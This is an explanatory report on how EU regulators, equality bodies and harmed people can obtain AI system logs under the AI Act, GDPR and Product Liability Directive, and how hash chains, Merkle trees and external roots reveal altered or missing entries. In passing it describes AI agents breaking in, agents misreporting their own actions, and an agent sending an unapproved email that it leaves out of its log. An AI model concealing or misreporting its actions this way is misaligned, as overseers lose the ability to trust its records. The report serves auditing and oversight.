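Public authorities have the widest access to AI logs, but they must request them. The AI Act gives the public no right to read the logs, so people harmed by an AI system must rely mostly on data protection and product liability law for access. Data protection law also limits how long a firm can keep logs that an investigator might want.

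### What authorities can demand

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21* page gives the basic rule. When a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must give it access to the automatically generated logs that the provider controls. The article sets no deadline and applies from the same dates as the logging duties, so no authority can use it before 2 December 2027.

Article 21 covers only providers. In the January 2028 example, an authority could use it to get the applicant's score from the vendor, but the employer holds the entries showing whether a recruiter opened the shortlist. Article 26 requires the employer to cooperate but doesn't specify what the employer must hand over.

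According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, Article 74 of the AI Act applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, to everyone the Act covers, including deployers. That regulation lets authorities open investigations on their own initiative, inspect premises unannounced and require firms to supply documents and data. Article 74 lets them use some of these powers remotely, which suits logs stored on a server better than an office visit does.

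Authorities also get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require it. To get the source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks based on the documentation and data have failed to settle the matter. Because of the second condition, a provider could delay access to the code by proposing another test.

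Source code might show why the hiring tool misread a date, if the fault was in the code that extracts facts from CVs. It would show much less about a language model, whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights. Article 74(13) doesn't mention weights, so an authority that wanted them would have to rely on its more general powers.

If the vendor also built the underlying model, the AI Office usually acts in place of the national authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lets the Office ask for information by "simple request", which a firm may decline, or require it by a decision. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. These powers are separate from the Office's powers over the models themselves.

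Under this arrangement, the AI Office can demand the vendor's logs, while the national authority still supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects the vendor can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If the applicant had complained in March 2028, the Office's answer could have arrived after the vendor was free to delete the entry. The Office would need to use its power to order retention well before that deletion date.

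Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights also have access. Under Article 77, as amended by the EU's Omnibus, they send their request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body is probably better than a product regulator at recognising discrimination, but under this article it now depends on the regulator for the evidence. It can still ask a firm directly where other laws give it that power.

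### What a rejected applicant can obtain

The AI Act lets the applicant complain and request an explanation, but not read the log. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful because it gives applicants a right to a copy of the personal data the employer holds about them. This would normally include the score and the facts that the tool took from the CV. The employer must usually reply within a month. If the vendor stores the data on the employer's behalf, the employer has to get it from the vendor, which avoids some arguments about who "controls" the log.

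In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that his right of access covered the logged dates and purposes of each consultation, but not normally the names of the employees. By the same reasoning, an applicant could probably find out when a recruiter opened the application, but not which recruiter.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person stop a firm from deleting their data if the firm no longer needs it but the person needs it for a legal claim. The person can also require the firm to stop using the data for other purposes. If the applicant in the example had sent this request with the access request in June 2028, they would probably have saved the entry that the vendor could delete on 11 July. But few applicants know about this right, and this one didn't yet suspect discrimination.

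In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that the employer's refusal to disclose any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer that refuses to produce a log it still has therefore risks strengthening the applicant's discrimination claim.

### Reports after a serious incident

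Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also has a final deadline, counted from the day it learns of the incident:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
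- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate without delay, and the authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the article has had little practical effect.

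The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025 and circulated a draft that September (European Commission, 2025). The draft leaves out incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, for which developers have a separate duty.

While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. If the hiring vendor discovered that its tool had marked down a whole ethnic group, it could notify the authorities and start retraining the tool the same day. A careful vendor would save a copy of the old version first, because otherwise nobody could rerun the rejected applications on it.

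The ban on investigations that alter the system doesn't explicitly cover logs. Automatically deleting entries after six months isn't obviously such an investigation, so a vendor could let the deletion continue while preparing its report. The text doesn't clearly exclude this reading, though it would be a poor one for a rule meant to preserve evidence. The ban also doesn't bind the company that runs the underlying language model, which might replace the model the next day for unrelated reasons.

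Some evidence will have disappeared before anyone notices an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The text that a system assembles for its model before each answer often exists only in working memory. If the system didn't log that text at the time, a duty not to alter the system after an incident won't recover it.

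### What notified bodies see before release

Notified bodies, the independent organisations that governments approve to check products before sale, will not normally inspect a hiring tool's logs, because providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own compliance. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need a notified body, according to recital 43 of the EU's Omnibus. Annex I products such as medical devices go through the checks in their own product laws.

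For a face recognition system, the notified body examines the technical documentation and can get the training and test data. It can also ask for further tests or run its own, so it can check that a test search produces a log entry with the right time, database and matching image. If all other means fail to settle a question, it can request access to the trained model and its parameters.

The notified body can't see logs of real use when it assesses a system, because the system isn't in use yet. A certificate for a biometric system can last up to four years. During that time, the notified body audits the provider's quality management, but it has no general duty to read the logs of the police forces that bought the system. It could approve a logging function that the police later set up badly.

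There may also be too few of these bodies. Buscemi and colleagues say their gradual designation is one cause of uncertainty about how firms can prove compliance. The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI, under conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for Annex I products begin. To continue after that, a body needs approval under the AI Act itself and must specify which technologies it can assess. The categories of technology include "Agentic AI".

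### How many countries have an authority

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In the latest official count, from March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. A version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page from about the same time lists Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. It marks the last three as awaiting final adoption, so only five were definite.

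A more recent, unofficial count by artificialintelligenceact.eu found that by 17 June, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves notified bodies. Another twelve had made only some of these appointments, and six had made none. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus appeared in late July, reports that several countries still have to appoint authorities for some systems.

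By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every country met its duty to notify. The discrepancy may come from counting different things. Countries already have many regulators for toys, lifts, medical devices and other products, and each could supervise AI in its own field. That doesn't help the rejected applicant much, because no product regulator was already responsible for hiring software.

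A designated authority may still be unable to interpret a log. It needs staff who can tell a faulty extraction from a low score, and enough of them to handle complaints about systems ranging from exam software to border checks. Even the AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget process. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

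Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three levels of access to evidence. An investigator may have the model and its training data, only the logs and settings of the deployed system, or only what an outsider can observe. In their example, an AI financial adviser starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data, and the advisory firm can trace the conversations. The regulator starts with only the harmful advice and must ask for the rest, and firms have no standard method for handing it over. The AI Act gives regulators the right to ask, but an understaffed regulator may not know which of several hundred kinds of log entry to request.

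### Claims for compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people another way to obtain logs. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. National courts apply it through each country's law.

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital's AI patient monitor sounds an alarm late, and a patient suffers brain damage and sues the manufacturer. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so unexplained log codes might not be enough.

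If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the monitor was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble says that this includes a product that lacks a logging function the law requires.

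These rules encourage firms to build in logging, but their effect on how long firms keep logs is less clear. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted its log after six months has nothing to hand over, so the presumption for withholding evidence probably wouldn't apply. A manufacturer that distrusts its own product might therefore decide it is safest to delete its logs as soon as the law allows.

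Deleting the logs would often be a mistake. Patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but no more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one, as it might with an AI system whose logs are gone. The manufacturer would then have to show that the alarm had worked, without the log that would have been its best evidence. On balance, the directive gives firms a reason to keep logs, unless they expect the logs to count against them.

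The hospital may hold the only copy of the logs. It isn't the manufacturer and normally wouldn't be the defendant, so the patient would have to use national rules on evidence from third parties to get them. A manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with hospitals to save the logs of any alarm that staff report as late.

None of this would help the rejected applicant much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Under its preamble, neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough on its own for a claim. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in a wider range of cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

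### When data protection law requires deletion

An investigator would like a full log, kept for years, but the GDPR limits how much personal data a firm may collect and how long it may keep it. A firm must comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the Omnibus changes, leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions for matters such as detecting bias.

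The two laws can conflict over what goes into a log, even during the six months when the firm must keep it. Article 12 doesn't list the contents of a hiring tool's log, so an employer can't cite a provision of the Act requiring it to store an applicant's whole CV. The employer has to show that traceability depends on that text.

Possible discrimination claims are a good reason to keep a log for longer than six months, but the strength of that reason depends on national time limits. In Germany, an applicant normally has to claim compensation within two months of receiving the rejection, so an employer there would struggle to justify keeping logs for three years on that ground alone. Fines also encourage deletion, because the GDPR maximum for keeping personal data too long, 4% of worldwide turnover, is higher than the AI Act maximum for deleting logs too early.

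Logs of human oversight also contain data about workers. If a log records how long each recruiter spent on an application, a manager could use it to rank them by speed. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say over technology that can monitor staff. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets countries keep or introduce rules that protect workers better than the Act does. An employer could agree with its works council that only auditors may see individual times and that nobody may use them to judge performance.

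### Three ways to keep less personal data

Engineers have proposed several ways to keep a log useful while storing less about the people in it. These methods differ in what would remain of the rejected applicant's entry.

| Method | What remains in the log | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Score 41, experience 1 year, and a code instead of a name | The link to the applicant, if someone has deleted the list of codes |
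| Separate storage of personal content | Score 41 and a reference to a separate file | The facts from the CV, once someone deletes the file |
| Deletion of encryption keys | An unreadable entry | Everything except proof that an entry existed |

De-identification is the simplest way to limit what inspectors see, but it works badly for CVs. A former employer, a rare language and a graduation year can be enough to identify someone without a name. Removing those details protects the applicant but also removes what an investigator needs to see whether a hiring tool marked people down for foreign degrees. Even if codes replace the names, the GDPR still treats the log as personal data as long as the employer can match the codes to the names.

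With separate storage, the log contains the time, score and model version, and a second database contains the CV text under stricter access rules. The employer can delete the text after eight months and keep the log for three years to look for trends. This seems the best of the three for hiring, because most monitoring needs only the log. But an individual dispute usually depends on the text, so after the deletion the applicant could prove that the tool gave a score of 41 but not that it had misread a date. The score may also remain personal data if the employer can still connect it with an applicant.

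The third method encrypts each person's entries with a separate key. To delete someone's data, the firm destroys the key and leaves the encrypted entry in place. This suits logs that nobody is supposed to edit. It fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup or if somebody has already saved the readable text, and more powerful future computers could break the encryption. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote in its 2018 guidance on blockchains that making data practically inaccessible in such ways comes close to the effect of erasure, but it did not treat the two as the same.

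An employer that learned of a complaint could also abuse this process by destroying one key and calling it routine data protection. The log would still have the right number of entries in the right order. A sensible safeguard would be to require approval from someone outside the hiring department and a record of each deletion's date and reason. An authority could then see, for example, that the key for application A-20417 was destroyed the day after the complaint, and ask why.

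### Trade secrets

A hiring tool's log can contain commercial secrets, such as the vendor's instructions to the language model or the importance it assigns to each criterion. Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose.

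This limits what authorities can do with a log after they receive it. A vendor still has no general right to refuse a valid request, because the authority's duty of secrecy is what makes disclosure acceptable. But the applicant may learn less as a result. The authority might find that the tool had misread the date and order the vendor to correct it, yet not be free to send the applicant the log entry. And since the authority must eventually delete its copy, a person who sues years later may find that it no longer has the log.

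Courts have been less willing to treat secrecy as decisive. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the scoring had used her data. A firm that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. A vendor's strongest case for secrecy would concern its general scoring method. A record showing that the tool had logged one applicant's ten years of experience as one is unlikely to help a competitor.

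### What logging costs

Official cost estimates are old and don't give a separate cost for logging. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting its requirements would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS put documentation and record-keeping together at about €4,400 per system, but it used different assumptions, so its figure isn't simply a share of the Commission's. Both estimates predate the final text of the Act and AI agents that can produce hundreds of pages of records for one task.

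Storage is rarely the main expense of logging text. If a hiring tool handled a million applications a year and logged 50 kilobytes for each, a year's logs would take up 50 gigabytes and cost around €1 a month to store, at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte per month. Video from a railway station or a stream of medical images would cost far more.

Most of the cost is staff time spent deciding what to log, controlling who can read it, answering access requests and deleting entries on time. These tasks are a greater burden for a vendor with ten employees than for a large one. An investigation adds to the cost, and the Omnibus lets the AI Office recover all of its investigation costs from a firm that has broken the rules. A vendor that can find one applicant's entries in five minutes will spend much less on routine tasks and investigations than one that has to search six months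 of unlabelled files.

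## How can a regulator tell whether a log has been altered?

Article 12 of the AI Act does not mention tampering. Any duty to protect logs against it must come from the rule on traceability, the cybersecurity rule in Article 15 or, for firms that choose to follow them, the draft standards. Engineers already have cheap ways to make tampering detectable, but most work only if the vendor sets them up before anyone complains.

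### Does the Act require tamper-evident logs?

Traceability is the strongest basis for requiring tamper-evident logs, because nobody can rely on a record that the firm under investigation could have rewritten. CEN's draft expects authorities as well as providers to be able to verify things from the logs. This weakens the vendor's best reply, which is that logs mainly serve firms' own monitoring and a firm that trusts its staff can use an ordinary database for that. The argument from traceability is less clear for a hiring tool than for police face recognition, though an employer facing a discrimination claim also has a motive to edit its log.

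Article 15 is a weaker basis because, for now, it supports protecting a log from intruders but does little to restrict the log's owner. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That covers a hacker, but not an employer's IT manager who has the password, because the manager is authorised. Even a hacker might fall outside this requirement if they only edited yesterday's log, since that doesn't change the score the tool gave yesterday. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity in general, and a separate draft standard on cybersecurity, which CEN released for comment on 7 May 2026, could make that requirement more specific.

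The draft standards come closer to preventing a log's owner from altering it. Under ISO/IEC's draft, logging functions "shall" produce logs that accurately represent events, and entries "should" keep their integrity over time. The organisation must also protect the information in a way that accounts for users' different purposes. A regulator's purpose is to check the firm, so a vendor that took this clause seriously would also protect the log from its own staff. But the standard is voluntary, so a vendor could comply with Article 12 in some other way.

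Some researchers treat tamper-evidence as part of the duty anyway. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues includes, under Article 12, a question about alerts for attempts to tamper with the logging system. Racioppi (2026) argues in *Mandato* that the decisive property under Article 12 is a firm's ability to demonstrate the integrity and completeness of its logs. Under a draft internet standard on AI agents, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but the draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. All this is good engineering advice, but it doesn't change what the Act requires.

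An authority would therefore find it hard to fine a hiring vendor just for leaving its logs unprotected. It could fine the vendor for supplying an edited log, but it would first have to detect the edit.

### Hashes and hash chains

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect edits to a log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 115 records of AI agents' work, changed one thing in a copy of each, and asked readers whether the record they were reading had been altered. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

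A much better check is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that a computer calculates with a public formula such as SHA-256. A SHA-256 hash is always 32 bytes long, whatever the length of the data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Someone who noted a file's hash in January can check in June whether the file has changed, without having kept a copy.

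For the hashes to match, the data has to be identical to the last character. If an update makes a hiring tool write "10.0 years" instead of "10 years", the hash changes even though the meaning is the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem with a standard encoding that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers.

Storing a separate hash next to each log entry would achieve little, because anyone who edited the entry could replace its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each calculation:

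`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)`

Here H is the hash formula, the two bars mean "followed by", and h_i is the hash stored with entry i. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

Take three entries for the applicant rejected on 10 January 2028, whose ten years of experience the tool misread as one. Suppose the vendor later changes the middle entry to "10 years" to hide the mistake. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

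| Entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CV received | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Experience: 1 year (later changed to 10 years) | b052 | e93a |
| 3. Score: 41 | 4f8d | 1b67 |

If the vendor changes only the text, the check fails at entry 2, because the new text hashes to e93a while the log still contains b052. If the vendor also replaces b052 with e93a, the check fails at entry 3, whose stored hash depended on b052. The chain is consistent again only if the vendor also recalculates every later hash.

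Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording and chaining one event took about 48 millionths of a second on an ordinary computer. At that speed, a vendor could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute. Signing the entries doesn't help if the vendor holds the signing key, because it can sign the new version too. A chain that only the operator holds will therefore reveal a clumsy edit or a damaged disk, but it offers little protection against an operator that wants to deceive.

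The solution is to give the latest hash to somebody outside the firm. If the authority had received 4f8d on the evening of 10 January, the vendor could still rebuild its chain in June, but the new chain would end in 1b67. The authority would see the difference without having stored any CVs. The method covers every entry made before the vendor hands over the hash. It doesn't reveal changes the vendor made earlier that day, and it doesn't cover later entries until the vendor hands over another hash.

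Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and missed the one to the last event, because no later hash depended on it. It also missed every "fork", where an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Both versions are internally consistent, so the only way to detect a fork is to compare them with each other or with a hash stored externally. With external hashes, the system detected all the edits and forks.

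A firm can correct a mistake in a hash chain by adding a new entry and leaving the old one unchanged. A vendor that deletes entries after six months can still check the remaining entries if it keeps the hash of the last deleted entry and starts the check from there. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the readable content of old entries but keeps their hashes, and records the erasure as a new entry in the chain.

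### Merkle trees

To check one entry out of a million in a plain hash chain, a regulator has to work through every entry between that one and the hash the regulator received. Most of those entries concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs.

Suppose a log has four entries. The computer hashes each one, giving A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so the vendor only needs to deposit the root with an outsider.

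An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log that produced a given root. To prove that the third of four entries is in the log, the vendor supplies that entry and two hashes, D and AB, without showing the other three entries. The regulator hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the root it received earlier.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Doubling a single entry 20 times gives a log of 1,048,576 entries, so its proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports measurements that fit this pattern, with 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

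A consistency proof shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight overnight. The vendor sends a hash that covers entries five to eight, and the regulator combines it with yesterday's root. The result should equal today's root. If the vendor had edited one of the first four entries, the two would not match. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

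These proofs contain hashes of other applicants' entries, not the entries themselves, so they fit the rule that authorities may request only the data they strictly need. However, short entries can be guessed from their hashes. For example, anyone could hash every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matches, so the system should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

### Timestamps, locked storage and secure hardware

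A vendor can also get a trusted timestamp from an outside service. It sends the service a hash of the log, and the service adds the date and time and signs the result. This proves that the data existed by then, so the vendor can't write an entry in June and claim it dates from January. Under EU law, a "qualified" timestamp from an approved service also carries a legal presumption that its time is accurate and the data intact, so whoever disputes it has to show otherwise. But timestamping services normally don't publish what they have signed, so a vendor could get stamps for two versions of the same day's log and later produce the more flattering one. To prevent this, the vendor should send each stamp to the regulator or to its customers as soon as it is issued.

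A transparency log deals with that problem by publishing the hashes in a public Merkle tree. Browser makers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. A public blockchain does the same, but no single operator runs it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison, it is the only option that doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. That helps when two companies blame each other for what their agents did. It matters less under the AI Act, because the law already names a public authority that could receive the hashes.

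Write-once storage, which US stockbrokers once had to use, prevents files from being overwritten or deleted until a set date, rather than revealing changes afterwards. But it also blocks deletions that the law requires, such as those of face images after a court has denied authorisation to the police. Locking only the hashes and keeping the personal data in ordinary storage is safer.

Secure hardware protects the logging program itself. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, in which a program runs without the machine's administrator being able to change it. The chip can sign a statement containing the running program's hash, which an authority can compare with the hash of the version it has examined. This can reveal that an employer has installed an altered logger, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

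| Method | What it protects against | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lodged with the authority | Later changes to earlier entries | The authority, to keep the hash safe |
| Trusted timestamp | Backdating and later changes | The timestamping service's clock and signing key |
| Transparency log | Later changes, and different versions for different people | The log's operator, and somebody who compares the roots |
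| Public blockchain | The same, without an agreed operator | The network, to stay available and keep its history |
| Write-once storage | Overwriting and early deletion | Whoever runs the storage and controls its settings |
| Secure hardware | Replacement of the logging program | The chip maker and its keys |

Write-once storage in the employer's own data centre may add little protection if the same manager controls both the log and the lock that prevents changes to it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an append-only log run by the operator can provide tamper evidence, but still requires people to trust the operator.

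### Recent designs for AI agents

Few agents have any of this today. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes that log itself. One of the three adds a checksum. Dai and colleagues used a language model to classify each framework from its source code. A second model, from another company, gave the same result for 15 of the 16 and also passed none of them.

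Researchers have proposed several remedies in 2026. Zhang's paper of February 2026 argues that people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Agents must submit their actions to Zhang's program, PunkGo, which adds each one to a Merkle tree. Recording an action took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. In one test, Zhang bypassed the program and changed an entry directly in the database, and the inclusion proof failed, revealing the change.

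PunkGo protects a computer's owner from the agents that run on it, but a regulator needs protection from the owner. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the program, change the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export its roots but doesn't yet deposit them anywhere, so an employer could use it and still rewrite the log. Producing proofs also gets slower as the log grows, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries.

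Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder for disputes in which the operator may be the dishonest party. It chains events, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 and records each root on a public blockchain. Each event takes up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Recording the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller groups shorten the period in which an operator can alter events unnoticed. At one event a second, groups of ten shorten it from 100 seconds to ten, but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

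This overhead is trivial for an agent that takes several seconds to decide what to do next. But the tests used mostly artificial workloads, with only 38 events from real agents, and the dollar figures assume fixed prices. The paper also lists limits that hashing cannot remove. Nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. An operator can delay lodging its roots, and if it loses the underlying records, the hashes prove only that something once existed. The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, which was among the most useful evidence in the investigation of the OpenAI agents' break-in.

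Other designs cover narrower problems. Racioppi's *Mandato* sits between an agent and its tools, checks each request against a signed authorisation, and chains the decisions. It's meant to use qualified EU timestamps, which would suit European courts, but it is still being built and has no measurements. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress entries between one timestamp and the next. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines whether a decision can still be recovered after a system has acknowledged it. The paper describes its prototype as a local evidence mechanism because it has no public witness. It also says that logging alone doesn't satisfy the human oversight rules in Article 14.

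A hiring vendor doesn't need most of these measures. Hash chains and Merkle trees are decades old, and a vendor could add either to an existing log with free software. Persuading the vendor to send the resulting hashes to somebody else is harder.

### An unaltered entry can still be false

All these methods show that entries are unchanged. They do not show that the entries were true when the system wrote them.

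Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records kept by the software that runs a coding agent, then made the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them.

An unaltered log can be wrong even if no one was dishonest. A perfect set of proofs would confirm that the hiring tool's entry "Experience: 1 year" hadn't changed since 10 January, but the entry would still be wrong about the applicant. Agents can also be wrong about their own actions. PunkGo records the actions an agent reports without checking, for example, whether a file it reported saving exists.

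CEN's draft includes accuracy in its definition of integrity, so matching hashes alone don't establish integrity. To test accuracy, an authority has to compare the log with another source, such as the CV itself or the email server's records. Hashes also don't reveal events that the system never recorded.

### How an integrity audit could work

Suppose the rejected applicant complains on 1 June 2028, while the vendor is still required to keep the log, and on 5 June the vendor changes "1 year" in the log to "10 years". Whether the authority can detect the change depends on what it received in January.

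1. Before the first sale, the vendor gives the authority a description of the exact format of its entries, the hash formula, and the public key for checking its signatures. ISO/IEC's draft already requires the technical documentation to specify the structure of the log data, so much of this should exist.
2. Every night, the vendor sends the latest root and the number of entries. The authority records when they arrived and sends a receipt. A year of roots takes up about 12 kilobytes.
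3. From one root to the next, the vendor also sends a consistency proof. The authority's software checks it automatically, so an edit to older entries would show up within a day.
4. After the complaint, the authority requests the applicant's entries, with an inclusion proof for each that leads to the root of 10 January. If it suspects a wider pattern, it requests all the entries for the period and rebuilds the tree itself.
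5. On receiving the files, the authority hashes them and sends the vendor the result, so that neither side can later accuse the other of changing the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend similar steps for preserving AI models and datasets.
6. The authority recalculates the root with its own software, not the vendor's, and compares it with the one it stored in January.

The Act doesn't require a vendor to take the second and third steps. A harmonised standard could recommend them, and a ministry buying a hiring tool could require them in the contract. Without either, the authority can still ask for the latest root on the day it opens a case, before revealing which entries it wants. This makes later edits risky for the vendor, though it won't expose earlier ones.

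The calculation can show that the roots match or that they don't, or it can be inconclusive because something is missing. Zhao advises auditors to agree with the operator beforehand on what will count as a failure. If the result is inconclusive, they should name the record that would have settled the question, and they should report a lost log as a failing in its own right. This is sensible because a firm might otherwise prefer losing a log to handing over one that fails the check.

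A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because a faulty disk could have damaged the entry or an update could have changed how the tool writes numbers. The authority should ask the vendor to explain the mismatch and then test the explanation. For instance, if an update was the cause, converting the entry back to the old format should reproduce the January root.

The authority could try to recover the original figure by guessing, even though a hash can't be turned back into the original text. It already has the rest of the entry, including the random number, so it could replace "10 years" with every figure from 0 to 50 and recalculate the root each time, which would take a computer less than a second. If only "1 year" produced the root from January, the authority would know that somebody had changed the entry and what it originally said.

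## How can a regulator tell whether events are missing from a log?

A log is complete if it contains every event it should. Completeness is harder to check than integrity because hashes cover only the entries that were written. If the hiring tool had never written the entry about the applicant's experience, the hashes from January would still match in June.

Zhao proves a general version of this point. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every email an agent sends. In one history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third email that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both histories, so an investigator can't tell which one is true without a record that somebody else wrote.

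### Four reasons an entry may be missing

Take the recruitment agent that searched the web in March 2028 and found an article about a different person with the applicant's name. If its log has no entry for the search, there are four possible explanations:

- The vendor never chose to log web searches.
- The logging component failed, for example because the disk was full.
- The search took place outside the logged system, for instance on a server that the vendor's logger didn't cover.
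- Somebody withheld the entry, either by stopping the agent from writing it or by removing it from the copy given to the authority.

The legal consequences depend on why the events are missing. Leaving out searches by design may breach Article 12, while removing an entry from the authority's copy could count as giving misleading information. A brief failure may be nobody's fault. If the vendor has followed ISO/IEC's draft and justified its choice of events in the technical documentation, an authority can read it to investigate whether the vendor left out searches by design. Investigating the other three explanations requires evidence about what happened while the agent was running.

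Entries can go missing even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. In 19 of 28 runs, its record looked complete and orderly but lacked tool calls that the model had made. When the model made several tool calls at once or filled in a call incorrectly, the software rejected the attempt and recorded neither the attempt nor the rejection.

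The table compares the main checks by the cause of the missing entry.

| Check | Never chosen for logging | Logger failed | Action outside the logged system | Entry withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | No | Often | No | Sometimes |
| Regular "still running" entries | No | Yes, if the whole logger stops | No | Rarely |
| Logging outside the agent | Yes | Yes, unless both loggers fail | Only if the action passes that point | Yes, if someone independent keeps the record |
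| Test transactions | Yes, for the actions tested | Only during the test | Sometimes | Yes, if the firm can't recognise the tests |
| Other firms' records | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

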